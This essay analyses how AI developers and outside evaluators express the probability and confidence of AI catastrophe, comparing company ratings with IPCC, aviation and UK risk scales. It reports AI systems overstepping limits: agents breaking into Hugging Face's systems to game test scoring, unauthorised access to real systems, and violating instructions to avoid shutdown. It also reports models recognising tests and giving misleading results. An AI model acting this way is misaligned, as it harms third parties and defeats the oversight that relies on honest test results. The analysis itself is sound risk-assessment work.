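Six days after the Opus 5 card came out, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were taking cybersecurity tests without their usual safeguards, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment to "low". It repeated this rating on 1 September in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and again later that month for Claude Opus 5.5.

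Anthropic attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after the incidents, so the new rating doesn't mean the September models behave worse. In its automated behavioural tests, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5, both of which had a "very low" rating. A customer comparing the cards might conclude that Opus 5 is safer, when much of the difference in ratings comes from when Anthropic wrote the cards.

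The evidence clearly changed between July and September, but it is harder to tell whether the probability did. For a coin, doubt leaves the estimate at 50%. For a probability already close to zero, doubt mostly raises it, because it has little room to fall. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% if Anthropic's tests are reliable and 5% if they miss something important. If Anthropic is 98% sure of its tests, the overall chance is

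0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% ≈ 0.2%.

If the incidents reduce that 98% to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 0.6%. On this reading, Anthropic now thinks a catastrophe is more likely and was right to raise the rating. But "increased uncertainty" could also mean that Anthropic's best estimate stayed the same and it became less sure of that estimate. An IPCC author would report the first as a change in likelihood and the second as a change in confidence.

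Anthropic treated a similar doubt differently elsewhere in the August report. It kept the risk from automated AI research at "low" but said it was less confident in this rating than before, according to a Benzinga article on Webull. So Anthropic raised one rating because of doubt and left the other unchanged, much as IPCC teams in 2007 handled doubts about their models in different ways. There may be a good reason for the difference, but readers can't tell what it is from the ratings.

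Anthropic also changed how it described the outcome. In July, it rated the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions substantially enable. In the September summary, it rated the risk of "catastrophic harm", which should be less probable because only some significantly harmful outcomes are catastrophic. If both phrases are read literally, Anthropic gave a higher rating to a narrower event, and the increase is larger than it looks. But Anthropic probably meant the same thing both times.

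### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the definition from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

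The wording became firmer over the next few weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company now believed Astra did meet it.

"Cannot rule out" sets a burden of proof rather than stating a likelihood. Airport staff clear a terminal when they can't rule out a bomb in an unattended bag, although hardly any such bags contain one. OpenAI's use of the phrase means only that it put the probability that Astra is Critical above the highest level at which it would still treat Astra as safe to handle normally. The announcement doesn't give that threshold. If the threshold was 1%, OpenAI might have thought a Critical capability very improbable in early August, but if it was 30%, OpenAI must have thought it a serious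 prospect.

The phrase was still useful because it was enough to trigger precautions under OpenAI's rules. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions during training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would also slow development until it had the right safeguards. If OpenAI had waited until it could confidently say "likely", the model would have stayed under weaker controls for longer.

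"Treated as High" works the same way. In February, OpenAI had applied the safeguards for its High cyber level, one below Critical, to a model as a precaution. Anthropic "conservatively treated" several models as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. These are decisions about safeguards, and a reader who counted them as findings would overstate what the companies had established. Anthropic acknowledges that once the safeguards are in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed the threshold. Another test would then be of little use for deciding on safeguards, because the result couldn't change the decision. In September, however, Anthropic moved from a precaution to a finding when it *judged*, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 can give this kind of help with weapons.

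Phrases like "cannot rule out" may become more common even if no model becomes more dangerous, because the tests are becoming too easy for the models. Anthropic used a set of AI research tasks as "rule-out" tests. A model that failed them probably lacked the ability to speed up AI research greatly, but a model that passed didn't necessarily have it. Opus 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so the set can no longer rule out that ability. Anthropic now relies mainly on its staff's experience that Opus 5 isn't close to replacing its researchers, and on measures of how fast the company is progressing. Outsiders will find this evidence harder to check than a test score.

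OpenAI's firmer judgement in September still depends on a vague definition. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws, but those flaws may have been in its training data. OpenAI then tested it on 20 newer flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and Astra found and exploited two more that were previously unknown. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. Someone still has to judge whether these results amount to "many" critical systems and how much the experts helped.

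Google DeepMind uses an alert threshold, which a model should reach before it reaches one of the company's "critical capability levels". In 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for a critical level of cyber capability but had not reached the level itself. This is more informative than "cannot rule out", since it places the model below the critical level. Passing the threshold is also a reason to prepare, but the company gives no probability that the next model will reach the critical level.

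### What outside evaluators report

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, and called none of these figures robust.

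A made-up example shows how the scoring can matter so much. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in 50, fails honestly in 20 and cheats in 30:

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 50 out of 100, or 50% |
| Left out | 50 out of 70, or 71% |
| Counts as success | 80 out of 100, or 80% |

Under the first rule, this task length is the model's time horizon. Under the other two, the model still succeeds well over 50% of the time at this length, so its horizon is longer. It could be many times as long if success falls slowly as tasks get longer.

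METR's longest estimate is at least 24 times its shortest, and an average would have hidden this gap. More tests wouldn't close it, because the estimates use different definitions of success. The lowest estimate is the right one for someone who wants to know what work the model can be trusted with. METR published all three and called none robust, which kept the estimates separate from its opinion of them, although it used no fixed scale.

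The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models from the leading companies. In August, it reported that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and ran it without cyber safeguards. The report is good evidence of what the model can do under those conditions, but it doesn't show how often the public version would do the same.

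Developers publish results of this kind too, and readers need to know how many tests lie behind them. OpenAI simulated a difficult cyber test to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, but OpenAI's text doesn't give the number of tests. If there were 100, a model that misbehaves 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect record. A perfect record in 1,000 tests would be much stronger evidence, because a model would have to misbehave only about 0.3% of the time to have the same chance.

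### One judgement in two other forms

Here is Anthropic's September rating as an IPCC author might write it, with everything that had to be invented in italics:

"*If Anthropic keeps its present safeguards*, it is *exceptionally unlikely* that misaligned actions by its models will cause a global catastrophe *by the end of 2027* (*medium confidence*)."

A US intelligence analyst might write:

"There is *a remote chance* that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models will cause a global catastrophe *by the end of 2027*. We have *low confidence* in this judgement, because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests have increased our uncertainty."

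"Exceptionally unlikely" means a probability of at most 1%, and "a remote chance" means 1% to 5% on the US scale. Either could pass for "low", but few governments would respond to a 5% chance of a global catastrophe as they would to a 0.05% chance. The summary of the September card gives readers only some of what they would need to choose between them:

| What a reader needs | What Anthropic's summary gives |
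|---|---|
| Outcome | "Catastrophic harm" |
| Probability | "Low rather than very low" |
| Confidence | "Increased uncertainty", without a level |
| Reason for the change | Incidents in cybersecurity tests |
| Period | None |
| Safeguards and amount of use assumed | None stated with the rating |
| Agreement among the assessors | None |

The outcome also needs a more careful definition than either version gives. The July card describes an action that *raises the odds* of a later catastrophe, so an assessor must estimate both how likely the action is and how much it would raise those odds. If there is a 5% chance of such an action, and it would raise the probability of a catastrophe by ten percentage points, the model adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 percentage points to the overall risk. "Very low" could describe the 5% or the 0.5, and a reader who wants to compare Anthropic's models with other dangers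 needs the 0.5. An IPCC team might also give no likelihood and report only evidence and agreement.

### Who checks the developers?

A developer has an interest in rating a model's risk as low, because it can then usually release the model sooner. OpenAI's admission that Astra is Critical is fairly credible because it came with delays and restrictions on the product, though it also advertises how powerful the product is. OpenAI's judgement that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm needs more checking, because it allowed the release to go ahead.

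Anthropic has published embarrassing facts about itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in safeguards that the company disclosed in its August Risk Report, where it also downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), welcomes this candour, assuming that "they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Only someone with access to the company can test that assumption, since a reviewer who checked the logic of a report would probably not discover that a filter was off.

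METR and an internal team that hadn't written the report both reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report. Anthropic let them read the passages it withheld from the public, asked whether it was right to withhold them, and made some edits in response to their reviews (Anthropic, 2025). For METR's later investigation of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic went further and agreed to provide transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let its employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can continue only if both sides consent, so Anthropic could still end the investigation before METR was satisfied.

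Reviewers also need access early enough for their findings to matter. In a letter to Anthropic about its incidents, US congressman Greg Casar pointed to a failure at OpenAI. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Casar notes that, according to OpenAI's own report, an internal team saw the company's models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but nobody escalated the matter. An outside evaluator working at OpenAI in May might have raised the alarm, whereas a review of its next published risk rating would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

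## Can evidence and agreement be rated for AI catastrophe?

IPCC authors can rate evidence and agreement without giving a probability, so an assessor could do the same for AI catastrophe even if she had no idea how likely it was. Her ratings would depend heavily on the claim. Each of these three goes further than the one before:

1. No current method guarantees that autonomous AI agents follow instructions.
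2. More capable AI systems could escape human control.
3. Loss of control over AI will cause human extinction this century.

### Rating the three claims

For each claim, the assessor can sort the evidence into documented incidents, laboratory tests, theory and analogy.

Incidents alone are strong evidence for the first claim. In the July 2026 test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, they attacked mainly to work out how the test was scored and get around the scoring. METR and Redwood Research, both outside organisations, investigated at OpenAI's invitation, so the evidence doesn't depend only on OpenAI's own account. Anthropic's models gained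 unauthorised access to real systems in separate incidents. The United Nations panel also reports laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.

A single proven violation shows that the method in use at the time did not guarantee obedience. Several violations, from different developers and settings, justify rating the evidence "robust". Agreement appears to be high, since the UN panel's 40 members included much the same claim in their summary. The assessor can therefore have very high confidence in the claim. But the claim is weak, because it would be true even if agents disobeyed only once in a million tasks.

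The second claim needs to be more precise, because almost anything "could" happen. A narrower version is that AI agents better than people at most mental work would be able to evade human control if safeguards were no better than today's. The incidents are relevant, but they involved less capable systems, and none was a lasting loss of control. The main theoretical argument is that a system can pursue almost any goal more effectively if it keeps running and gains resources, so it might resist a shutdown even if nobody intended that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that this depends on the system and the constraints around it. Analogies, such as the arrival of a more intelligent species, add little because experts dispute them.

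"Medium evidence" seems fair for the second claim, and agreement is probably medium too. The research group AI Impacts published a survey of AI researchers in September 2026, in which 46% thought that powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Concern is only a rough guide to what the researchers believe, but the result suggests that the field is divided. The assessor could reasonably report medium confidence, though a stricter one might choose "low" because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet.

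For the third claim, there are no incidents and no test of the whole sequence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an argument for extinction has to explain more than a terrible disaster. It must also show why people living in many different places and circumstances would fail to intervene, survive and adapt. The evidence is limited because it is mostly theory, and surveys show that agreement is low.

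| | No method guarantees obedience | More capable systems could escape control | Loss of control causes extinction this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incidents** | Agents broke out of tests and attacked real systems | The same incidents, with less capable systems | None |
| **Laboratory tests** | Systems violated instructions to avoid a shutdown | The same tests; models also recognise when they are in a test | None of the whole sequence |
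| **Theory** | Hardly needed | Continued operation and resources help with most goals | People must fail to intervene, survive and adapt |
| **Analogy** | Hardly needed | Disputed | Disputed |
| **Evidence** | Robust | Medium | Limited |
| **Agreement** | High | Medium | Low |
| **Confidence** | Very high | Medium | No level allowed |

When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the IPCC's guidance allows authors to report only those two terms, not even "low confidence". The claim that loss of control will cause human extinction this century and the claim that it will not both get these ratings, because the evidence for each is equally thin and the same experts disagree about both.

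### Why confidence in the first claim doesn't carry over

The rating falls when the claim moves from existing systems to hypothetical ones, and again when it moves from an AI escaping to everyone dying. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar sequence, from observed mechanisms to plausible extrapolations to existential outcomes, and warn that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole pathway.

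Suppose the first claim is 99% certain, and three more things must happen for extinction to follow. More capable systems must escape control, people must fail to regain it, and nobody must survive. If each of these has a 10% chance, given the steps before it, the chance of extinction by this route is

0.99 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.1%.

If each has a 90% chance, the result is 72%. Someone who is almost sure of the premise could therefore reasonably give either figure. Raising the premise's probability from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point to the larger figure.

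Evidence that AI agents disobey mattered more when people doubted that they did. Raising the probability of that premise from 50% to 99% nearly doubles the estimated chance of extinction, whatever the probabilities of the other steps. Now that the premise is close to certain, another incident of disobedience adds little unless it also provides evidence about a later step. For example, OpenAI's staff saw its models communicating without authorisation weeks before the Hugging Face attack and nobody escalated the matter, which is evidence about whether people would intervene in time.

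Sienicki and Sienicki recommend studying these steps separately. Researchers could estimate how often people detect a specified dangerous action in time, and how often they stop it once they've detected it. These estimates would apply only to the systems and conditions tested, and extinction could also happen in other ways. But an assessor could rate these findings using direct evidence, which she can't do for extinction.

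### What surveys show about agreement

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round, in December 2024, it invited 19,874 people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and analysed 1,580 responses. It asked respondents how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

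*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of only 5% in the 2023 round. But the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when few of them have changed their minds.

In 2023, the middle 90% of researchers' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). But how much researchers agree depends on the claim. In the latest survey, about three-quarters of them put the chance below 25%, so they largely agreed that a catastrophe is less likely than not. They disagreed about whether its probability is negligible, a question that matters more to a government deciding on precautions.

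The survey doesn't directly test the third claim. The general question has no deadline, covers any way that AI might cause the outcome, and includes cases where people survive but permanently lose power. A researcher who answers 10% might put extinction itself at 1%.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. Researchers gave an even chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave 2098. The questions sound alike, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers are 56 years apart. A small difference between two surveys about catastrophe may therefore be weak evidence of what experts think.

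In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median was 12% for domain experts and 2.13% for superforecasters, who are skilled generalists. Yet the forecasters most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. If they expect much the same developments over the next few years, those developments may not settle their disagreement.

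*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a later work by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives one reason for the disagreement. Optimists and pessimists both thought faster progress would raise the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would go as far as killing 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. More tests of AI systems won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how people would respond to a warning.

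The institute also found that, if AI advances rapidly, experts attribute about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. Two experts could agree on that share even if one puts the total risk at 3% and the other at 30%.

Uncertainty comes from experts' own doubts as well as from disagreement between them. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), experts forecast many aspects of AI's progress and effects. Their own uncertainty and their disagreement each made up about half of the total variation. In the survey of economic forecasts by Karger and colleagues, disagreement made up only about 16%. A low rating for agreement can therefore reflect much of the uncertainty on some questions but only a small part on others.

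### Who answered, and what had they read?

Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded. If 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and nothing is known about the others, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5% to 95%. It is probably much closer to 51% than those limits imply, but the survey alone can't establish that.

A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected to the previous round, which had a 15% response rate. The reader argued that many researchers aren't worried about AI, may not have opened the survey, and would probably have answered differently. The organisers had taken some steps to limit this bias. In a *FAQ*, AI Impacts responds that people underestimate how robust the survey is because they misunderstand its method.

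Selection could also bias the result in the other direction. AI Impacts thinks its sample under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. Some of these staff are very worried. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, as putting the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives about one in two in an interview series by Palisade Research, a non-profit. But Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that those who agreed to talk mostly had something to say. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders are alarmed, but they don't reliably indicate how many are.

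Surveying only specialists in AI risk is also a problem, because people who think a danger is imaginary rarely spend their careers on it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, almost all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Of those who gave a region, 79% were from North America or Europe, and two people were from Africa. Only 4% of those who gave an employer worked for a leading AI company. These experts know the arguments better than a random group of AI researchers would, but an assessor shouldn't treat their agreement as agreement across the whole field.

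Experts may also agree because they have read the same things. In an extreme example, Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 large language models from 33 developers in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The human answers from 2023 varied five times as much. The explanations for 18% of the models' answers referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys, and that they may convey a consensus that doesn't exist.

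Nobody should count 241 models as 241 experts, but human experts can have a milder version of the same problem. If the errors of *n* experts have a correlation of *r* with each other, their average is only as accurate as the average of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent experts. With 1,489 researchers, the number who answered the questions on extinction, and a correlation of just 0.1, that comes to about ten. A larger sample would hardly help. An assessor would learn more by finding a few experts who had reached their views from different evidence.

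An assessor should avoid counting a survey twice. If she uses the AI Impacts survey to raise the evidence rating, as the IPCC's guidance would allow, she can't also treat its results as a separate measure of agreement.

### One low rating or two positions?

"Low agreement" can mean that experts' answers are scattered across the whole range or clustered around two positions. In the second case, a single range or average hides the gap, so a reader would learn more from both positions and the reasons for them.

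It isn't clear that AI researchers form two camps. In the latest survey, about half of them gave less than 10%, a quarter gave between 10% and 25%, and a quarter gave more, which looks like a wide spread. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute studied the disagreement between 11 "AI skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. But it chose these participants because they disagreed strongly about existential catastrophe by 2100, so the study can't show that the field as a whole is split in two, though it can help explain why people disagree.

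An assessor could therefore give the overall claim a low rating and, where experts disagree about an identifiable step, describe each position separately. She might write: "Evidence that loss of control would cause human extinction this century is limited, and agreement is low. Some experts expect earlier disasters to make governments act in time, and others do not." She could then rate the evidence for each position, as Tucker and colleagues asked the UN panel to do. This takes more space than a single rating, so it makes most sense for disagreements that would affect a decision.

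### Objections to rating confidence

Evidence about AI goes out of date quickly. The AI Impacts survey was 21 months old when it came out, and its participants answered before any of the summer's incidents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a newer poll of 103 researchers, from October 2026. Of these, 30.4% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8% thought it not at all plausible. But the poll is small and covers a different outcome, so comparing it with the AI Impacts survey wouldn't show whether opinion has changed.

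Some evidence lasts, however. A documented case of an agent evading its safeguards remains proof that this can happen, while a test showing that a model can't do something may be out of date when the next model arrives. To account for evidence that ages, an assessor can date each rating, name the systems it covers, and give less weight to tests of old models, as a GRADE reviewer would for indirect evidence.

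Evidence that isn't public is harder to deal with. Developers hold the logs and many of the test results, and they can choose what to release. If a company publishes ten reassuring tests, readers can't tell whether it ran ten or thirty. Outside investigators sometimes get access, as METR and Redwood did, but at the company's invitation. An assessor can still rate the published evidence if she identifies what is missing and allows for the chance that companies withheld bad results. Missing data are a reason to be less confident that a system is safe, as well as less confident that it is dangerous.

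Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to the UN panel, leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass a certain test 20% of the time, and a safe one 95% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

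0.1 × 0.2/(0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%.

Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test half of the time and always passes when it does. It then passes 60% of the time overall, and a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only to 6.6%. A failure is still strong evidence of danger, since it raises that chance to 47%.

So evasion mainly weakens the evidence that a model is safe. (An agent might also break rules in a test that it would follow outside one, which would make it look less safe than it is.) Evasion is a reason to lower the confidence rating of claims that depend on good test results, but those claims should still be rated, because without a rating a reader would probably take a passing result at face value.

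The most serious practical objection is that officials may treat low confidence as a reason to wait. President Bush did this with the Syrian reactor, though waiting carried little risk in that case. With AI, governments face the "evidence dilemma", in which good evidence may arrive too late to act on.

A low rating is itself information about risk. A city would close a bridge if engineers had low confidence that it could carry traffic, but might leave it open if they reported low confidence that it would collapse, although the evidence could be the same. An assessor can reduce this problem by rating both "the system will escape control" and "the system will remain under control". When both ratings are low, readers can see that the evidence isn't reassuring. Doubt about a very small probability also tends to raise the estimate, as Anthropic's doubt did if its change of rating in August reflected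 a higher estimate.

However, low confidence alone can't justify precautions. We have little evidence about how a hostile alien fleet would behave, but no government should spend much preparing for one. AI is different because agents that evade their safeguards already exist, and there is at least medium support for the claim that more capable ones could escape control. The ratings of the earlier claims therefore help a government decide how seriously to take the last one.

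### Strength of knowledge

In one method from risk science, assessors always give a probability, even if the knowledge behind it is weak, and rate that knowledge as strong, moderate or weak. Terje Aven, who later objected with Ortwin Renn to the IPCC's account of confidence, developed the method with Roger Flage in 2009. Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts broadly agree, and the processes involved are well understood. It is weak if any one of these is seriously lacking.

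Under this rule, knowledge about the first of the three claims is strong. The second claim got "medium" ratings on the IPCC's grid, but knowledge about it is weak here because nobody understands how systems much more capable than today's would behave. Knowledge about the third is weak on every criterion. Because one serious gap is enough for a "weak" rating, this method leaves less to an assessor's judgement than the IPCC's, but it gives the same rating to a claim with one serious gap as to a claim with four.

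*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains how assessors can give a probability as a range and compare it with familiar events. A 25–50% chance lies between the chance of two heads in two coin tosses and the chance of one head in one toss. An assessor of AI catastrophe might say that the probability lies between about 0.1%, the chance of ten heads in a row, and 12.5%, the chance of three heads in a row, and that the knowledge behind this range is weak. The port engineer, who needs some overall probability, could use that more easily than "limited evidence, low agreement". But newspapers could quote the 12.5% without mentioning that the knowledge behind it is weak.

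Wilson and colleagues emphasise that rating knowledge as "weak" isn't a criticism of the assessment. A team that uses sound methods and is open about its poor data may do better work than a team that has good data but hides its assumptions. This matters for AI because authors who see a low rating as an admission of failure will be tempted to raise it.

They also reviewed evaluations of whether hiring software treats applicants fairly and found that 75% of the results included no estimate of how much they might vary. If tests of dangerous capabilities have the same fault, assessors will find it hard to rate the evidence from them.

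### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim might be that releasing an AI model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined how sure anyone could be of such a claim. They used "confidence" to mean the probability that the argument adequately supports the claim, which is closer to EFSA's single probability than to an IPCC confidence level.

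Barrett and colleagues used an existing template for an "inability" argument, which is an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause harm. The main claim depends on two others, that the model wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional cyber attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Each of these depends on further claims and evidence. The researchers applied Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers check the logic, search for doubts that could defeat the argument, and estimate how probable each component is. They then combined the estimates for seven components that make up a small part of the case.

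They did this in two ways. If all seven components must hold and are independent, the overall confidence is their product. With 99.3% confidence in each, this gives

0.993⁷ ≈ 95%.

The second method adds the doubts. Seven doubts of 0.7% make 4.9%, which again leaves about 95% confidence. This method is more cautious because the total doubt can't be larger than the sum, even if the components are related. If confidence in each component is 95%, which would be good for a claim about future attacks, overall confidence falls to 70% by the first method and 65% by the second.

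Barrett and colleagues conclude that developers would find it very hard to reach 99.3% confidence in each component, and that a full safety case would be harder still because it has many more components. Their result depends on an argument in which every component is necessary. A developer could reach higher confidence by using separate arguments for the same claim. If tests give 80% confidence that a model can't carry out an attack, and controls give 80% confidence that they would stop one, the chance that both arguments fail is 4%, provided they fail independently. If one hidden flaw could defeat both, the second argument adds much less.

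The same arithmetic applies to arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe. If an argument has seven necessary steps, each with a 90% chance of being true, the conclusion has about a 48% chance. Sceptics can fairly use this against a detailed story of extinction, and critics of AI companies can fairly use it against a detailed argument for safety. Neither calculation covers the whole risk, because a catastrophe could come by another route and a system could be safe for a reason the argument left out.

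To estimate probabilities, Barrett and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, consider one another's reasons and revise their answers. They used large language models in place of human experts so that others could repeat the process and inspect the reasoning. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and Kauk's results are a reason for caution, because models that share training data can give closely matching answers without independent grounds for them.

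Even so, Barrett and colleagues found that trying to put numbers on confidence can improve a safety case by revealing which doubts matter most. They recommend bringing in outside reviewers to look for flaws. They also note that standards for car electronics and aircraft software set how much safety work a given level of risk requires. No such standard exists for the most advanced AI, so each developer must decide for itself how much is enough.

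## What would a scale for AI catastrophe need?

The IPCC's lowest likelihood term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers every probability from 0% to 1%, so it would apply to both a 1% and a 0.001% chance of an outcome that would kill all eight billion people. Expected deaths would be 80 million in the first case and 80,000 in the second. EFSA's "almost impossible" covers the same range, and the US intelligence scale has no term for probabilities below 1%.

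Even officials who distrust expected deaths as a guide when probabilities are tiny need finer bands, because they have to decide which risks are small enough to ignore. Their distrust is reasonable, since anyone can make a far-fetched story look important by multiplying its probability by eight billion.

### Scales that go lower

Emergency planners use a scale built for unlikely events, which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) divides into five bands of below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The top band starts at 25% because, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, every risk in the assessment is fairly unlikely. By contrast, half of the IPCC's ten terms describe outcomes that will probably happen.

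Aircraft engineers need much lower bands. The training firm Sassofia (2024) summarises the European terms, which are defined by probability per flight hour. A "remote" failure has a probability between about 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000, an "extremely remote" one between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million, and an "extremely improbable" one at most 1 in a billion. The US regulator, the FAA, also defines "extremely improbable" in words, as a failure that nobody expects during the combined working life of all aircraft of that type. The two definitions roughly agree. If 2,000 aircraft each fly for 50,000 hours, a failure with a 1 in a billion chance per hour has about a 10% chance of ever happening.

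The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the figure of 1 in a billion came from. Faults in aircraft systems were causing about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and the rule's designers wanted fewer than one. They assumed that about 100 failures could cause a fatal accident in a large aircraft, so they divided the target by 100 to get a limit for each failure of 1 in a billion per flight hour.

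Someone setting limits for AI would have to divide up the risk in a similar way. Suppose a government will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe each year. It expects 20 leading models to be in use, and each could cause a catastrophe in ten ways. If it shares out the risk equally, each way for each model can have at most a 1 in 200,000 chance a year. A scale for rating individual models therefore needs lower bands than a scale for the whole world.

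Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose such a scale. They adapt a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, and their likelihood levels fall by factors of ten from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 million. The table shows how three scales would treat four probabilities of human extinction:

| Probability | Expected deaths | IPCC | UK register | Wisakanto and colleagues |
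|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 40 million | Exceptionally unlikely | 0.2–1% | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 4 million | Exceptionally unlikely | Below 0.2% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 400,000 | Exceptionally unlikely | Below 0.2% | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 40,000 | Exceptionally unlikely | Left out | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

"Left out" reflects a rule in the UK method that planners set aside any scenario with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening over the next one to two years. The rule appears in a document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published.

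Wisakanto and colleagues lose some of this detail when they combine likelihood with severity into a single rating from 0 to 9. For their worst outcomes, which kill at least 500 million people, the rating changes only once for every two likelihood levels. A 1 in 200 chance and a 1 in 2,000 chance both get an 8, so a reader needs to see the likelihood level as well.

### Can experts tell the bands apart?

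There isn't much evidence that people can place very small probabilities on a scale with tenfold bands. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both the experts in its 2022 tournament and members of the public about the probability of extinction. When it asked for odds instead of percentages and gave examples of rare events, the public's estimates fell by about six orders of magnitude, or six bands on such a scale.

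In the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a post about the tournament, an institute staff member expects a smaller effect among experts, most of whom had already thought about the question, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Another commenter agrees, but points out that a drop of even three or four orders of magnitude would make a massive difference. The staff member also says that forecasting low probabilities is "very little studied".

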